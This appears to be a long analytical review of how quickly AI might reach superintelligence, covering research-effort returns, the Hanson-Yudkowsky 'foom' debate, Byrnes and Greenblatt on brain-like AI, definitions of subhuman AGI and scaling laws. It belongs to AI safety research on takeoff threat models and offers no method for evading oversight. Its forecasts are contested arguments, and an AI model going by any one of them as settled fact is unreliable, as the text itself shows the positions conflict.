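On present evidence, rising difficulty doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. It would if returns were well below 1 and automation didn't greatly speed up progress. Returns may well be that low once experiments are taken into account, but automation probably would speed up progress a lot.

Suppose that λ is 0.6 and β is 1, so the returns are 0.6 and no explosion is possible. Automation then suddenly gives a company 46 times as much research effort, which makes progress about ten times as fast. The pace drops with every doubling, but software still improves 256-fold in about a year, compared with three years at the old pace.

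A 46-fold increase in researchers is plausible. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least two million top researchers, provided that expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems, while leading companies now employ thousands. But the need for experiments could make the burst of progress much smaller. If labour is only a third of research input, 46 times as many researchers add up to about 3.6 times as much research effort, and progress only about doubles in speed.

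Nobody knows how much software has to improve beyond human level to produce superintelligence, so it is unclear whether a burst like the first one would be enough. Rising difficulty is a good reason to expect progress to slow eventually, and it supports Thorstad's doubts about growth through many orders of magnitude. The need for computing power to run experiments is a stronger reason to expect a slow takeoff, and that need could remain even if intelligence turned out to be simple.

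## One simple core or many separate parts

How much warning people would get of human-level AI depends partly on whether intelligence comes mostly from one compact learning algorithm or from many separate methods and a great deal of knowledge. This is true even if human-level AI arrives on the same date either way.

Suppose human-level AI takes 20 discoveries and researchers make one every six months, so the work takes ten years. If each discovery adds a twentieth of the final ability, then after five years there is a system with half the final ability, which people can use and study to prepare for the next one. If the system does nothing useful until it has all 20, outsiders see no progress for ten years, and then all of the ability appears at once.

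### Architecture or content

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. "Foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff. They debated again in person in 2011, and Hanson's *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011) summarises both positions. According to Hanson, the key issue is how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. Architecture is the general design of a mind, as opposed to the particular things it knows.

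In the scenario they debated, a research team finds one powerful insight and builds an AI around it. The AI finds further insights faster than all other teams combined and rebuilds itself to use each one. It starts out knowing almost nothing, but it learns so well that within weeks it knows more than the rest of the world put together.

Hanson lists six reasons that Yudkowsky gave for expecting such insights. Two of them concern chimpanzees. Hanson had a different explanation for each of the other four:

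| Yudkowsky's evidence | Hanson's explanation |
|---|---|
| People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others | Clever people may have children together, abilities may support each other, or brains may differ in some general chemical resource |
| People make many specific errors in reasoning | Every mind trades accuracy for speed and cost, and the errors may do little harm in real decisions |
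| The invention of science brought progress in many fields | Science needed enough people in contact with each other, not a new kind of brain |
| Researchers who aim at general intelligence concentrate on architecture | They are a small group, and most AI researchers collect small insights |

These explanations weaken Yudkowsky's evidence but don't show that his conclusion is false. Hanson starts his own case with research on innovation, which finds that most value comes from many small improvements. Broadly useful innovations are rarer and usually need many smaller ones to support them. An insight that improved thinking in general would be about as broad as an innovation can be. Hanson adds that most successes in AI came when cheaper hardware let people run old methods on a larger scale, and that the biggest recent ones came from combining many small contributions.

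Hanson also cites Doug Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, the AI program whose architecture Yudkowsky most respected. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that the main obstacle was a lack of content, because a system that knows more can learn faster. He then built Cyc, a vast database of logically connected facts.

The success of language models supports parts of both positions. The forum post *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* includes among the easier predictions to judge Yudkowsky's claim that Cyc was not a promising approach. Language models overtook Cyc by learning from ordinary text with a general algorithm. But they needed enormous amounts of content and computing power, as Hanson expected, and large companies improved them over several years.

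A compact algorithm can gather content by itself, so architecture and content need not be rivals, as the debate treated them. It can also produce abilities that nobody designed. Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, recalls that Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* led many readers to expect self-reference to be the secret of intelligence. Today's AI systems can discuss themselves better than most people can, although engineers didn't have to build in anything about self-reference. A trained system may therefore have many parts that nobody had to discover individually.

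Even if researchers have to find many small insights, progress could be fast. A commenter on *Debating Yudkowsky* suggests that the first AI researcher better than any human might produce 10 or 100 times as many insights a week. Having many parts slows a takeoff only if something limits how quickly AI can find them, such as the need for experiments.

### The chimpanzee comparison

Yudkowsky's other two reasons were that humans completely dominate chimpanzees and that no chimp can work as a scientist. The two lineages split only about six or seven million years ago, so a fairly small change in brain design seems to have made an enormous difference. Steven Byrnes makes the same comparison in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He adds that humans went on to invent farming, computers and rockets without any further change in brain design, though none of these had much to do with life on the savannah.

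Hanson argues that people got ahead by accumulating insights through culture. Chimps have some culture, but language let people pass on what they knew more precisely, and free hands and wider ranges gave them more use for it. He thinks culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support.

An invented example shows how a small advantage could have such an effect. Suppose each generation in one group passes on 90% of its techniques and the next invents ten more. The group's total levels off at 100. In a second group that passes on 99%, the total levels off at 1,000. If both groups start with nothing, they have 65 and 96 techniques after ten generations, so the eventual tenfold gap is hard to notice early on. This fits another of Hanson's points, that whatever first set humans apart didn't immediately let them support a larger population and only made that ability grow faster.

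The history of our species supports Hanson. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. If the brain's design has stayed the same, as Byrnes says, it can't explain why some people hunted with spears and others built rockets, but accumulated knowledge can. The chimpanzee comparison is therefore weak evidence that a small change in design makes an individual mind vastly more capable.

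Human evolution could still be evidence for a fast takeoff. Something in the brain had to change before people could have so much culture, and that change may have been small. Our ancestors then had to build up their knowledge from nothing, whereas an AI can read the results, and its copies may be able to share what they learn faster than people can. But language models have already read much of what people have written, so AI already has some of the benefit of inheriting human culture, though a later system could learn more from the same text.

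The difference might also be mostly size. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* suggests that rat brains may already contain all the fundamental insights, and that evolution then had to solve problems such as supplying a bigger brain with oxygen. An engineer might only need to change one number and buy more chips. In that case, progress would depend on how quickly developers could add computing power.

### Byrnes's case for a simple core

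Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain works, defends a version of the sudden takeoff that Yudkowsky expected. He doubts that language models will ever become superintelligent, and expects superintelligence to come from a different, "brain-like" kind of AI that nobody has invented yet. He counts an AI as AGI only if it could found a company and build it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help.

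The main evidence in *Foom & Doom 1* is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Byrnes describes it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and he considers it the key to human intelligence. He adds that even someone who disagrees about the cortex should accept that the whole brain's design fits in a small genome. Eight billion people share basically the same design, and any of them can take up industrial design or learn to operate a new robot without anyone re-engineering their brain.

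Byrnes asserts that the cortex is uniform but does not argue for it at length. If he is right, evolution reused one unit, but that unit could still be complicated. By his own account, dozens of theories disagree about what the cortex's layers do. One commenter thinks the layers could embody at least six separate innovations and perhaps 20. Another, who has modelled the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, suspects that the cortex does roughly what language models already do. On that view, what language models lack is found elsewhere in the brain, and AGI will be a language model with additions.

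Byrnes measures the takeoff from the point where brain-like AI becomes clearly relevant to AGI, for example because people use it widely for intellectual work. He estimates that superintelligence would follow after 0 to 30 person-years of research. In *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, the same gap takes millions of person-years. Byrnes puts the elapsed time at two years or less, and possibly zero, because a single training run might pass both points.

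Byrnes also guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system, using a thousandth of the computation that went into the largest language models in 2022. A commenter complains that his most controversial claims rest only on his intuition.

He expects such a short gap mainly because of the simple core. He also argues that language models get most of their abilities by imitating human text, which makes them useful quickly but gives them no obvious way to go far beyond human knowledge. Brain-like AI, in his view, would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did with board games. Reaching human level would then be most of the work, and going further would take little more than extra training. Developers could also give the system more neurons, run it faster or make copies that share what they learn.

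This takeoff doesn't require AI to improve itself. Byrnes expects the recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation to be low once researchers have the right kind of AI, so ordinary human effort would be enough, and self-improvement would only shorten an already short takeoff. People who expect language models to cause a fast takeoff usually think that recalcitrance is high and rising, but that optimization power will rise even faster.

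### What would slow progress down

Byrnes challenges anyone who expects a smooth takeoff to name the obstacle that would cause it. The obstacle would have to leave brain-like AI able to do impressive things but keep it short of superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of work. A lack of speed or copies doesn't qualify if either is easy to increase. Byrnes can't think of any such obstacle.

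The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues in the comments that the first brain-like systems might be so inefficient that they need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime to match the best experts, while already being better than people at some tasks. Developers would run them in large data centres anyway. Greenblatt therefore expects a system that can automate much of AI research to appear on a big cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

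This meets Byrnes's challenge if the inefficiency takes long enough to remove. If efficiency doubled every 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace of software progress, a thousandfold improvement would take nearly four years.

In an addition from July 2026, Byrnes disputes the inference from language models. He argues that the usual story, in which a long series of improvements has made them many orders of magnitude more efficient, is somewhat misleading. To the extent that it is true, he thinks the reason is that language models rely on data and computing power in a way that brain-like AI wouldn't. One of the estimates Tadepalli used partly fits this explanation, because most of the measured gain came from changes whose benefits depend on the scale of training.

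If Byrnes is right, the four-year figure doesn't apply to brain-like AI. That removes one reason to expect slow progress, but brain-like AI could have inefficiencies of its own. A simple core can also take a long time to develop. Greenblatt points out that the core ideas behind language models would fit in a 30-page guide, yet getting the models to their present level took many years of research.

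Greenblatt's other main objection is that developers could combine early versions of brain-like AI with existing methods, for example by attaching them to a language model or having them imitate the best human data on a huge scale. Even a weak version might then be worth using, and the new approach would add to existing progress more gradually.

Byrnes replies that imitation would get in the way. If Alice automatically repeated whatever Bob said in the same situation, she would understand less than if she asked him what he meant. He also says his forecast covers only the gap between AI that can do impressive things language models can't and superintelligence, so a hybrid no better than a language model wouldn't count against it.

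Greenblatt's argument is stronger. Developers can benefit from imitation if they find any way to use the data, even one that isn't part of the brain's own algorithm. They already train language models by imitation first and by trial and error afterwards. Alice's case doesn't show that no such combination would work for brain-like AI, though that is possible.

The history of Go programs gives some support to both views. According to Greenblatt, one version of AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40 of its training, with less than a threefold increase in computation. But Greenblatt warns that a single training run can make progress look misleadingly fast, and notes that Go programs as a whole took many years to pass through the human range.

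Greenblatt estimates that in Go, going from a skilled player to far beyond the best human, a gain of 5.5 standard deviations, takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. He expects AI in general to gain more slowly when it reaches the level of top humans, by about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability for each tenfold increase in computation. At that rate, a gain of 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times as much computation.

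Another commenter argues that evolution must have built the brain from many innovations that were each useful, because it works in small steps and could not have produced a brain that did nothing until every part was there. Someone else replies that a person who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may get nothing from it until the last piece, even though inventors developed it from simpler engines that worked. The argument from evolution shows that there was a gradual route to the brain's design, but people who copy a finished brain may not follow it.

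Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 top-end chips will take an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before a better-equipped group builds powerful AI. He gives about a 10% chance to a less extreme surprise, in which AI suddenly advances by at least two years' worth of progress before it can fully automate AI research.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

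One objection to a simple core is that someone might already have found it, given how much money it would be worth. Byrnes replies that some valuable ideas, such as wheels on suitcases, came long after they were possible. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed, which was still unproved when he wrote despite a million-dollar prize. He says the proof need not be complicated, because many proofs that are elegant in hindsight took a lot of work to discover.

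On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

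The part of the comparison about timing holds up well. How long a problem has gone unsolved is a poor guide to how much longer it will stay unsolved, and this could also be true of finding a simple core. The math problem had gone unsolved for 167 years and was then solved with little warning. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

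The proof, though, looks more like Hanson's accumulation of many contributions than like one simple missing idea. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, says that on very early analysis it appears to use the full power of modern work in two large areas of mathematics.

A shorter proof may still turn up. According to Williams, mathematicians are working through a rival 900-page draft written without AI. Either way, the length of a proof about prime numbers is hardly evidence about the length of a learning algorithm.

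The proof counts more heavily against another of Byrnes's predictions, that language models would remain research tools like search engines and programming software and never become autonomous researchers. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search but credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, which a search engine could not have made. OpenAI had also released 706 significant mathematical results in October. In mathematics, at least, language models now do far more than Byrnes expected, although this proof relied on Alpöge's guidance and so was not fully autonomous research.

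Yudkowsky called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Whether he is right depends on how far the underlying ability extends. As Williams says, it may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. A computer can't check the work of starting a company this way, and the proof is little evidence of whether a language model could meet Byrnes's standard for AGI. Byrnes's claim that language models won't become superintelligent could still be true.

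If language models can do original research, they might discover the simple core themselves. Byrnes considered this possibility but doubted it mattered much, because he is mainly concerned with what happens after the discovery. But it would make superintelligence less likely to arrive in a world much like today's, as he pictures, because AIs capable of research would already be at work.

Better language models also move the starting point of Byrnes's forecast. He counts new commercial uses and visibly intelligent behaviour towards relevance, but expects brain-like AI to get little attention until it can do things that language models can't. As language models improve, brain-like AI has to be more capable to reach that point, so it is closer to superintelligence when it does. His two-year forecast could then come true even if brain-like AI took ten years to go from barely useful to superhuman.

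## What subhuman AGI is and whether it exists

If the argument from complexity is right, subhuman AGI will come before human-level AI. Some people think it arrived years ago and others think it could not last long, partly because they disagree about what counts as subhuman AGI.

How many kinds of task a system can do is separate from how well it does them. The chess program Stockfish plays better than any person but does nothing else, so it is narrow and superhuman. A toddler does a little of almost everything, mostly badly, so it is general but weak. Subhuman AGI is more like the toddler. It is general but worse than a competent adult at many tasks, although it may do others better than any person.

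### Four test cases

An AI with exactly the mental abilities of a chimpanzee could use simple tools and keep track of its allies and rivals, but it could not read, count change or follow a conversation. It would be general if judged on the problems that animals face, but if judged on the tasks that people care about, it would fall short of subhuman AGI because it couldn't attempt most of them. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out that apes presumably have general intelligence "despite being bad at spelling", and ask why apes aren't the standard.

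A two-year-old can't read, but will probably learn to. An AI with a toddler's abilities would therefore count as general only if the definition of AGI includes being able to learn tasks, not just being able to do them already. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI partly by this distinction.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is the clearest case of the four. It had the range of an AGI, since it could translate, write poems and produce working programs, but it fell short of human level because it was unreliable on facts and could not carry out long projects by itself.

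The leading agents of 2026, which are language models that can operate a computer, are harder to classify. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI that translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. It describes current models as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough". These agents are subhuman AGI too if a competent adult still does better on many tasks. Under the definition, strengths such as producing new mathematical proofs don't make up for those weaknesses.

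### Three ways to classify the same system

The best-known scheme of AGI levels comes from Google DeepMind. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rate AI on breadth (narrow or general) and performance. An "Emerging" system performs as well as or somewhat better than an unskilled human. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and higher levels require the 90th percentile, the 99th, and finally performance that no human can match. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks. In 2023 Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT competent at short essays and simple coding but weaker at most other tasks, so they called it "Emerging AGI".

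*Four Phases of AGI*, a forum post, instead defines "below-human AGI" as AI that is capable across many tasks but tends to be below human level on average. Its main examples are chatbots from the time of GPT-4. The next phase, "human-level AGI", covers systems that can do a wide range of the valuable tasks people do, though not necessarily all of them.

The same system can get very different ratings under these rules. Suppose a system reaches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on six tasks out of ten, and the 10th percentile on the other four. Its average is about the 63rd percentile, well above the typical skilled adult. But Morris and colleagues mention, without adopting, a rule that a system must reach a level on nine tasks in ten to be rated at that level. Under that rule, this system is still only "Emerging". If it then improves to the 50th percentile on three of its weak tasks, its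 average rises modestly, to about the 75th percentile, but its rating under the nine-in-ten rule rises to "Competent AGI".

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skills over some range of tasks. He rejects skill itself as the measure because enough built-in knowledge or practice can produce it. His definition takes into account how much the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how different the new tasks were from the old. If two programs play a new game equally well, one after 20 practice games and the other after 20 million, the first is far more intelligent by this definition. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) notes that the definition also avoids counting animals' inborn skills as intelligence, since those come from natural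 selection and not from the individual's learning.

| System | "Levels of AGI" | *Four Phases of AGI* | Chollet's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with a chimpanzee's abilities | Below the lowest level for general AI | Below-human, if it counts as general | Some intelligence, after allowing for inborn skills |
| AI with a toddler's abilities | Below the lowest level for general AI | Below-human, if it counts as general | High, because it learns so much from so little |
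| GPT-4 | Emerging AGI | Below-human AGI | Low for its skill, because it needed so much text |
| Leading agent of 2026 | Probably still Emerging AGI | Human-level AGI | Unclear from its skills alone |

Most of these placements are inferences from the definitions. The post suggests, as one possible view, that the human-level phase runs from 2025 to 2028. Genewein and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote "Levels of AGI", equate AGI with the "Competent" level and don't think current models have reached it. On that reading, an agent that can help with famous mathematical problems falls in the same category as the ChatGPT of 2023. The scheme also has no category for a chimp-level general AI, because even its lowest level requires the performance of an unskilled person.

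Other schemes make the vocabulary even less reliable. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), "weak" AGI performs at the level of an average human. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) has three levels, and the level directly above the systems of its time is "Superhuman AGI". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), divide generality into grades. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that "Levels of AGI" treats generality as all or nothing. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that anyone who defines AGI by performance can enlarge or narrow the set of tasks afterwards, and that the people claiming to have built AGI often choose the tasks.

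"Human-level" can also be a standard that few humans meet. Morris and colleagues compare an AI on each skill only with adults who have that skill, so its English writing is compared with that of adults fluent in English. No one is a middling accountant, chemist and translator of Portuguese at once, so a "Competent AGI" would have a wider range of skills than any person. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing AI on ten mental faculties, such as memory, attention and social cognition, and comparing it with a broad sample of adults who finished secondary school. They say that a system below the median on any of the ten has significant weaknesses. If scores on the faculties were independent, only one adult in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. The scores are correlated, so more adults would manage it, but most would still fall below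 the median on at least one.

Burnell and colleagues prefer a profile of strengths and weaknesses to a single score. Nobody can yet complete this profile, because good tests are scarce for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking).

### Why subhuman AGI should come first

A commenter on *The first AI probably won't be very smart* couldn't imagine a superhuman AGI before a chimp-level one, and called the point "borderline tautological". The commenter added the condition that AI would keep advancing in the same small steps as in previous decades, and without that condition the point isn't a tautology.

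Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote other writers who described the same progression. In 2005, Kurzweil expected narrow AI to "become less narrow" as developers combined more methods, and in 2014, Bostrom described machines rising from far below the human baseline to parity with it and then beyond. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this progression to climbing a mountain, where every climber who reaches the summit passes the three-quarter mark, whichever path they take. Similarly, if intelligence is a single quantity and grows without jumps, a machine can't become superhuman without first being subhuman and then human-level.

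So the argument works only if intelligence lies on one scale and progress along it is gradual. In 2014, the evidence for gradual progress came almost entirely from narrow systems such as chess programs. It showed that AI had improved gradually at particular tasks, but not that generality would also arrive gradually.

A weaker version also comes first in a trivial sense. Training usually starts from a network with random settings, which can do nothing, so a superhuman network must have been worse earlier in its training. But that earlier version might exist for a few hours without anyone testing it. The prediction matters to the speed of takeoff only if progress is gradual from one usable system to the next, not just within a training run.

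### Whether generality is all or nothing

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a forum post about the difficulty of controlling advanced AI, claims that a system either is an AGI or isn't, "with nothing in-between", and that its abilities grow dramatically once it becomes one.

The post mainly compares general intelligence to Turing-completeness. A computing system is Turing-complete if, given enough time and memory, it can run any program that any other computer can. Systems that fall just short of this are fundamentally more limited, and there is no halfway point. The post also compares general intelligence to probability theory, where a few simple requirements for consistent reasoning lead to a single set of rules. General intelligence might likewise have only one possible form, which a mind either has or lacks.

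According to the post, people can form a concept of anything that mathematics can describe. They can also combine simple things into larger ones, as when they see a long run of chess moves as a strategy or a crowd of traders as a market. The larger thing follows different rules from its parts, but people can learn those rules too, using pen and paper when memory runs out. Any mind that acts in a world bigger than itself would need this ability, because it can't know in advance what sorts of things it will have to understand.

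A comment on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* explains why having only half of the ability might be useless. A universally capable system needs both a way to model any new environment and an algorithm that can turn any such model into plans. With only the first, it could model an unfamiliar environment but couldn't plan what to do there.

The post's author also argues from animal behavior. If minds were just collections of special skills, we should regularly see animals such as octopuses succeed by methods no human could understand. We don't, because people can work out what any animal is doing and why. This is some evidence that human understanding is very broad. But explaining how a bat navigates by echoes doesn't enable anyone to do it, so this is only weak evidence of how well a general mind performs.

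Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, deny that people are general at all. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk disagree, arguing that brains can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They add that people seem general to themselves because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

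Both sides could be right. Even if generality is all or nothing, subhuman AGI is possible, because being able to do something eventually is different from doing it well. With enough added memory, a 1950s computer could run any modern program, but some programs would take it longer than a human lifetime. Similarly, a mind could be completely general in the post's sense and still be worse than a child at almost everything.

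The post largely accepts this. It allows that a "weak" AGI could exist if the general part of the system had little computing power, or if instincts usually overruled it. *Homo sapiens* had modern brains for many thousands of years before building civilisations. One commenter concluded that the jump in ability might end at or below human level, which would give people time to study the result. The author replied that nobody would recognise a weak AGI, because almost everything it did would come from its ordinary, specialised parts. It would look like a very good system of the old kind, so developers would go on training it until it was superhuman.

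The author also expects the weak stage to be extremely short. Language models have so much skill and computing power that a general component forming inside one would start with far more of both than it needed. It could go from weak to superhuman within a few steps of a single training run.

This reply drops the claim that nothing lies in between and argues instead that the stage in between would give no useful warning. That may be true, but it depends on how training works, and the analogy with Turing-completeness doesn't support it. Another commenter drew a different conclusion from the analogy. The threshold for Turing-completeness is so low that some computers with only one kind of instruction meet it. If intelligence has a similar threshold, AI might have crossed it decades ago, perhaps with the neural networks of the mid-1990s, and all progress since then would have been a matter of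 degree.

The post's view of language models allows a limited test of the claim. A language model told that the made-up word "vulpnftj" stands for −1 can add 3 to it and get 2. The post explains this as filling in the blanks of a procedure the model already has, and suggests that language models do everything this way, using an enormous stock of procedures. If so, they would produce only variations on what people already know. The post says that a system that isn't an AGI "won't actually contribute novel results".

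Language models have since contributed many original research results. Genewein and colleagues list several, including a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force. These results mean that at least one of the post's main claims is wrong. Either the models are general, and AI crossed the threshold without the sudden jump to overwhelming ability that the post predicted, or they are not general, and original research doesn't require generality.

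### Whether "subhuman" names a place on a scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel dispute the other premise, that intelligence lies on one scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. A mind is more general if it can achieve more kinds of goals in more kinds of environments. But there are enormous numbers of both, and there is no correct way to weight them.

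Suppose competent adults average 50 points on tests of language and 50 on tests of vision, and an AI gets 95 and 20. If language counts for 60% of the total, the AI's overall score is 65, and it is superhuman. If language counts for 30%, its score is 42.5, and it is subhuman. With thousands of abilities instead of two, someone can nearly always find another reasonable weighting that reverses the result.

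Using people as the standard doesn't solve this. Chilson and Schwitzgebel complain that the human standard shifts. Chess, for example, stopped counting as a sign of intelligence once machines mastered it. The standard also favours what humans are good at. People learn languages easily, but they have very small working memories and can't detect electric fields in water as some fish do. IQ tests don't help either, because a high score may go along with other abilities in humans, but language models can score above the human average without having those abilities.

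Genewein and colleagues defend the idea of a continuum with a measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. It averages a system's performance over every task that a computer could set:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the system, *V* is how well it does on task μ, and *K*(μ) is the task's description length. A task that takes one more bit to describe counts half as much. This measure gives every system a single score without referring to humans, so "subhuman" could mean scoring lower than a person.

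The measure still involves an arbitrary choice. Its weights depend on description length, which depends on the choice of computer, so changing the computer can reverse the ranking of two systems with different strengths. Nobody can calculate the measure exactly. Genewein and colleagues say they don't use it literally, and accept that a real system's abilities may be uneven compared with a person's.

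But "subhuman" can have a definite meaning without a single scale. An AI that is worse than a competent adult at every task on a list is below human level however anyone weights the tasks, and one that is better at every task is above it. The word becomes indefinite only when an AI is better at some tasks and worse at others. The definition of subhuman AGI counts the tasks on which an AI is worse, which avoids adding up scores, but someone still has to choose the list. Splitting arithmetic into ten tasks instead of one would make a system that is bad at arithmetic look much weaker.

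This defines subhuman AGI well enough for most purposes, provided that people say which tasks they mean, but it doesn't support the comparison with a mountain. An AI with uneven abilities may never pass through a stage of being roughly as intelligent as a human, because "roughly as intelligent" may have no definite meaning for such a system.

### The ladder and the uneven profile

The 2014 commenters imagined that AI would become about as intelligent as an insect, then a mouse, then a chimpanzee, and then a person. Each new system would have all the abilities of the last and some more. Some commenters discussed what an AI as smart as a dog might do.

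Instead, language models could write essays before any robot could look after itself as well as a mouse. Goldfeder and colleagues connect this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking, are often hard for computers, while chess is much easier for them than for us. Our ability to walk evolved over a very long time, but we did not evolve to play chess, so how hard a task feels to us is a poor guide to how soon a machine will do it.

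AI's performance also varies among tasks that look alike. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a field experiment in which management consultants did much better with AI on some realistic tasks and worse with it on others that seemed similar. A model may answer one question perfectly and then give a confident wrong answer to a slightly different one.

*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) reproduces this unevenness in a small artificial task. One set of rules turned a board of records into five sums. A second set used one of those sums, and information carried over from earlier boards, to set the probabilities of what came next. A network trained on the second set also learned the first, but with gaps, and these explained some of its mistakes on the second. Large models may have similar gaps in the more basic knowledge their skills depend on, but the experiment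 doesn't show how much of their unevenness this explains.

An uneven system can make strange mistakes without being unintelligent overall. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention image-recognition programs that confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle, and compare such errors to optical illusions, which we don't take as proof that people lack general intelligence. A single absurd failure or brilliant success is therefore weak evidence that an AI is far below human level or above it.

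Part of the original prediction was right. Broad systems that were worse than competent adults at most things came before better ones, and hundreds of millions of people used them. *Four Phases of AGI* dates this stage from GPT-3 in 2020 to about 2025, so it lasted about five years. Byrnes and *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* would deny that language models are general, and could reply that the prediction is still untested. Anyone who argues this would have to say which ability the models lack and why they can do so much else without it.

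AI can't be ranked on a single ladder from subhuman to superhuman, and it won't at any point be roughly equal to a person. Genewein and colleagues expect the first human-level AGI to already be superhuman at many tasks. Suppose an AI is five years of progress ahead of competent adults in mathematics and two years behind them in managing long projects. If it keeps improving at the same pace, in two years it will match them at managing projects and be seven years ahead in mathematics. When it reaches human level will depend entirely on its weakest abilities, and by then most of what people expected from superintelligence might already have happened.

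## What scaling trends show

A language model's core learning procedure can be written in a few hundred lines of code, though the software that runs it across thousands of chips is far longer. The network learns by guessing the next word in a passage. After trillions of guesses, it has learned grammar, arithmetic and a good deal of chemistry, stored in a form that researchers can only partly interpret.

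Training therefore undermines step 2 of the argument from complexity, which holds that nobody can master the complexity of intelligence quickly. The network acquires that complexity from data and computation, and developers can buy more of both. Their progress then depends on how much ability the additional data and computation produce.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a measured regularity that links a model's performance to its computing power, data and size. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that their error in predicting text followed a power law, roughly

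$$L = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

*L* is the loss, which is low when the model gave a high probability to the word that came next. *C* is the computation used in training, and *C*<sub>0</sub> is a constant. Ten times as much computation reduces the loss by 11%, because 10<sup>−0.05</sup> is about 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, times as much computation. These increases in computation are large, but they were predictable, so developers could decide in advance whether a larger model was worth the money.

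In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been building networks too large for the amount of text they trained on. Their formula separates the two:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{411}{D^{0.28}}$$

*N* is the number of adjustable values in the network, *D* is the number of words or word fragments in the training text, and 1.69 is an estimate of how unpredictable text would be even to a perfect model. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion values and trained on 300 billion fragments, which gives a loss of 1.99. Its successor, Chinchilla, used about as much computation on a network a quarter of the size and nearly five times as much text, which gives a loss of 1.94. Limited training text added 0.25 to Gopher's loss but only 0.16 to Chinchilla's, and this difference more than made up for Chinchilla's smaller network.

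These formulas describe how well models predict text, so they leave out most of what developers now do to improve a model. Since 2024, developers have added a large second stage of training by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and the training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. They also let models write out long chains of reasoning before answering, which uses more computation at run time and improves the answers.

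Epoch AI found that progress then sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. It found no speed-up on another test in which models had no external tools, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Part of the speed-up may be temporary. Reinforcement learning began as a small share of training costs, so developers could increase spending on it much faster than their total budgets, but they can't keep doing that once it makes up most of the cost.

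### METR's time horizon

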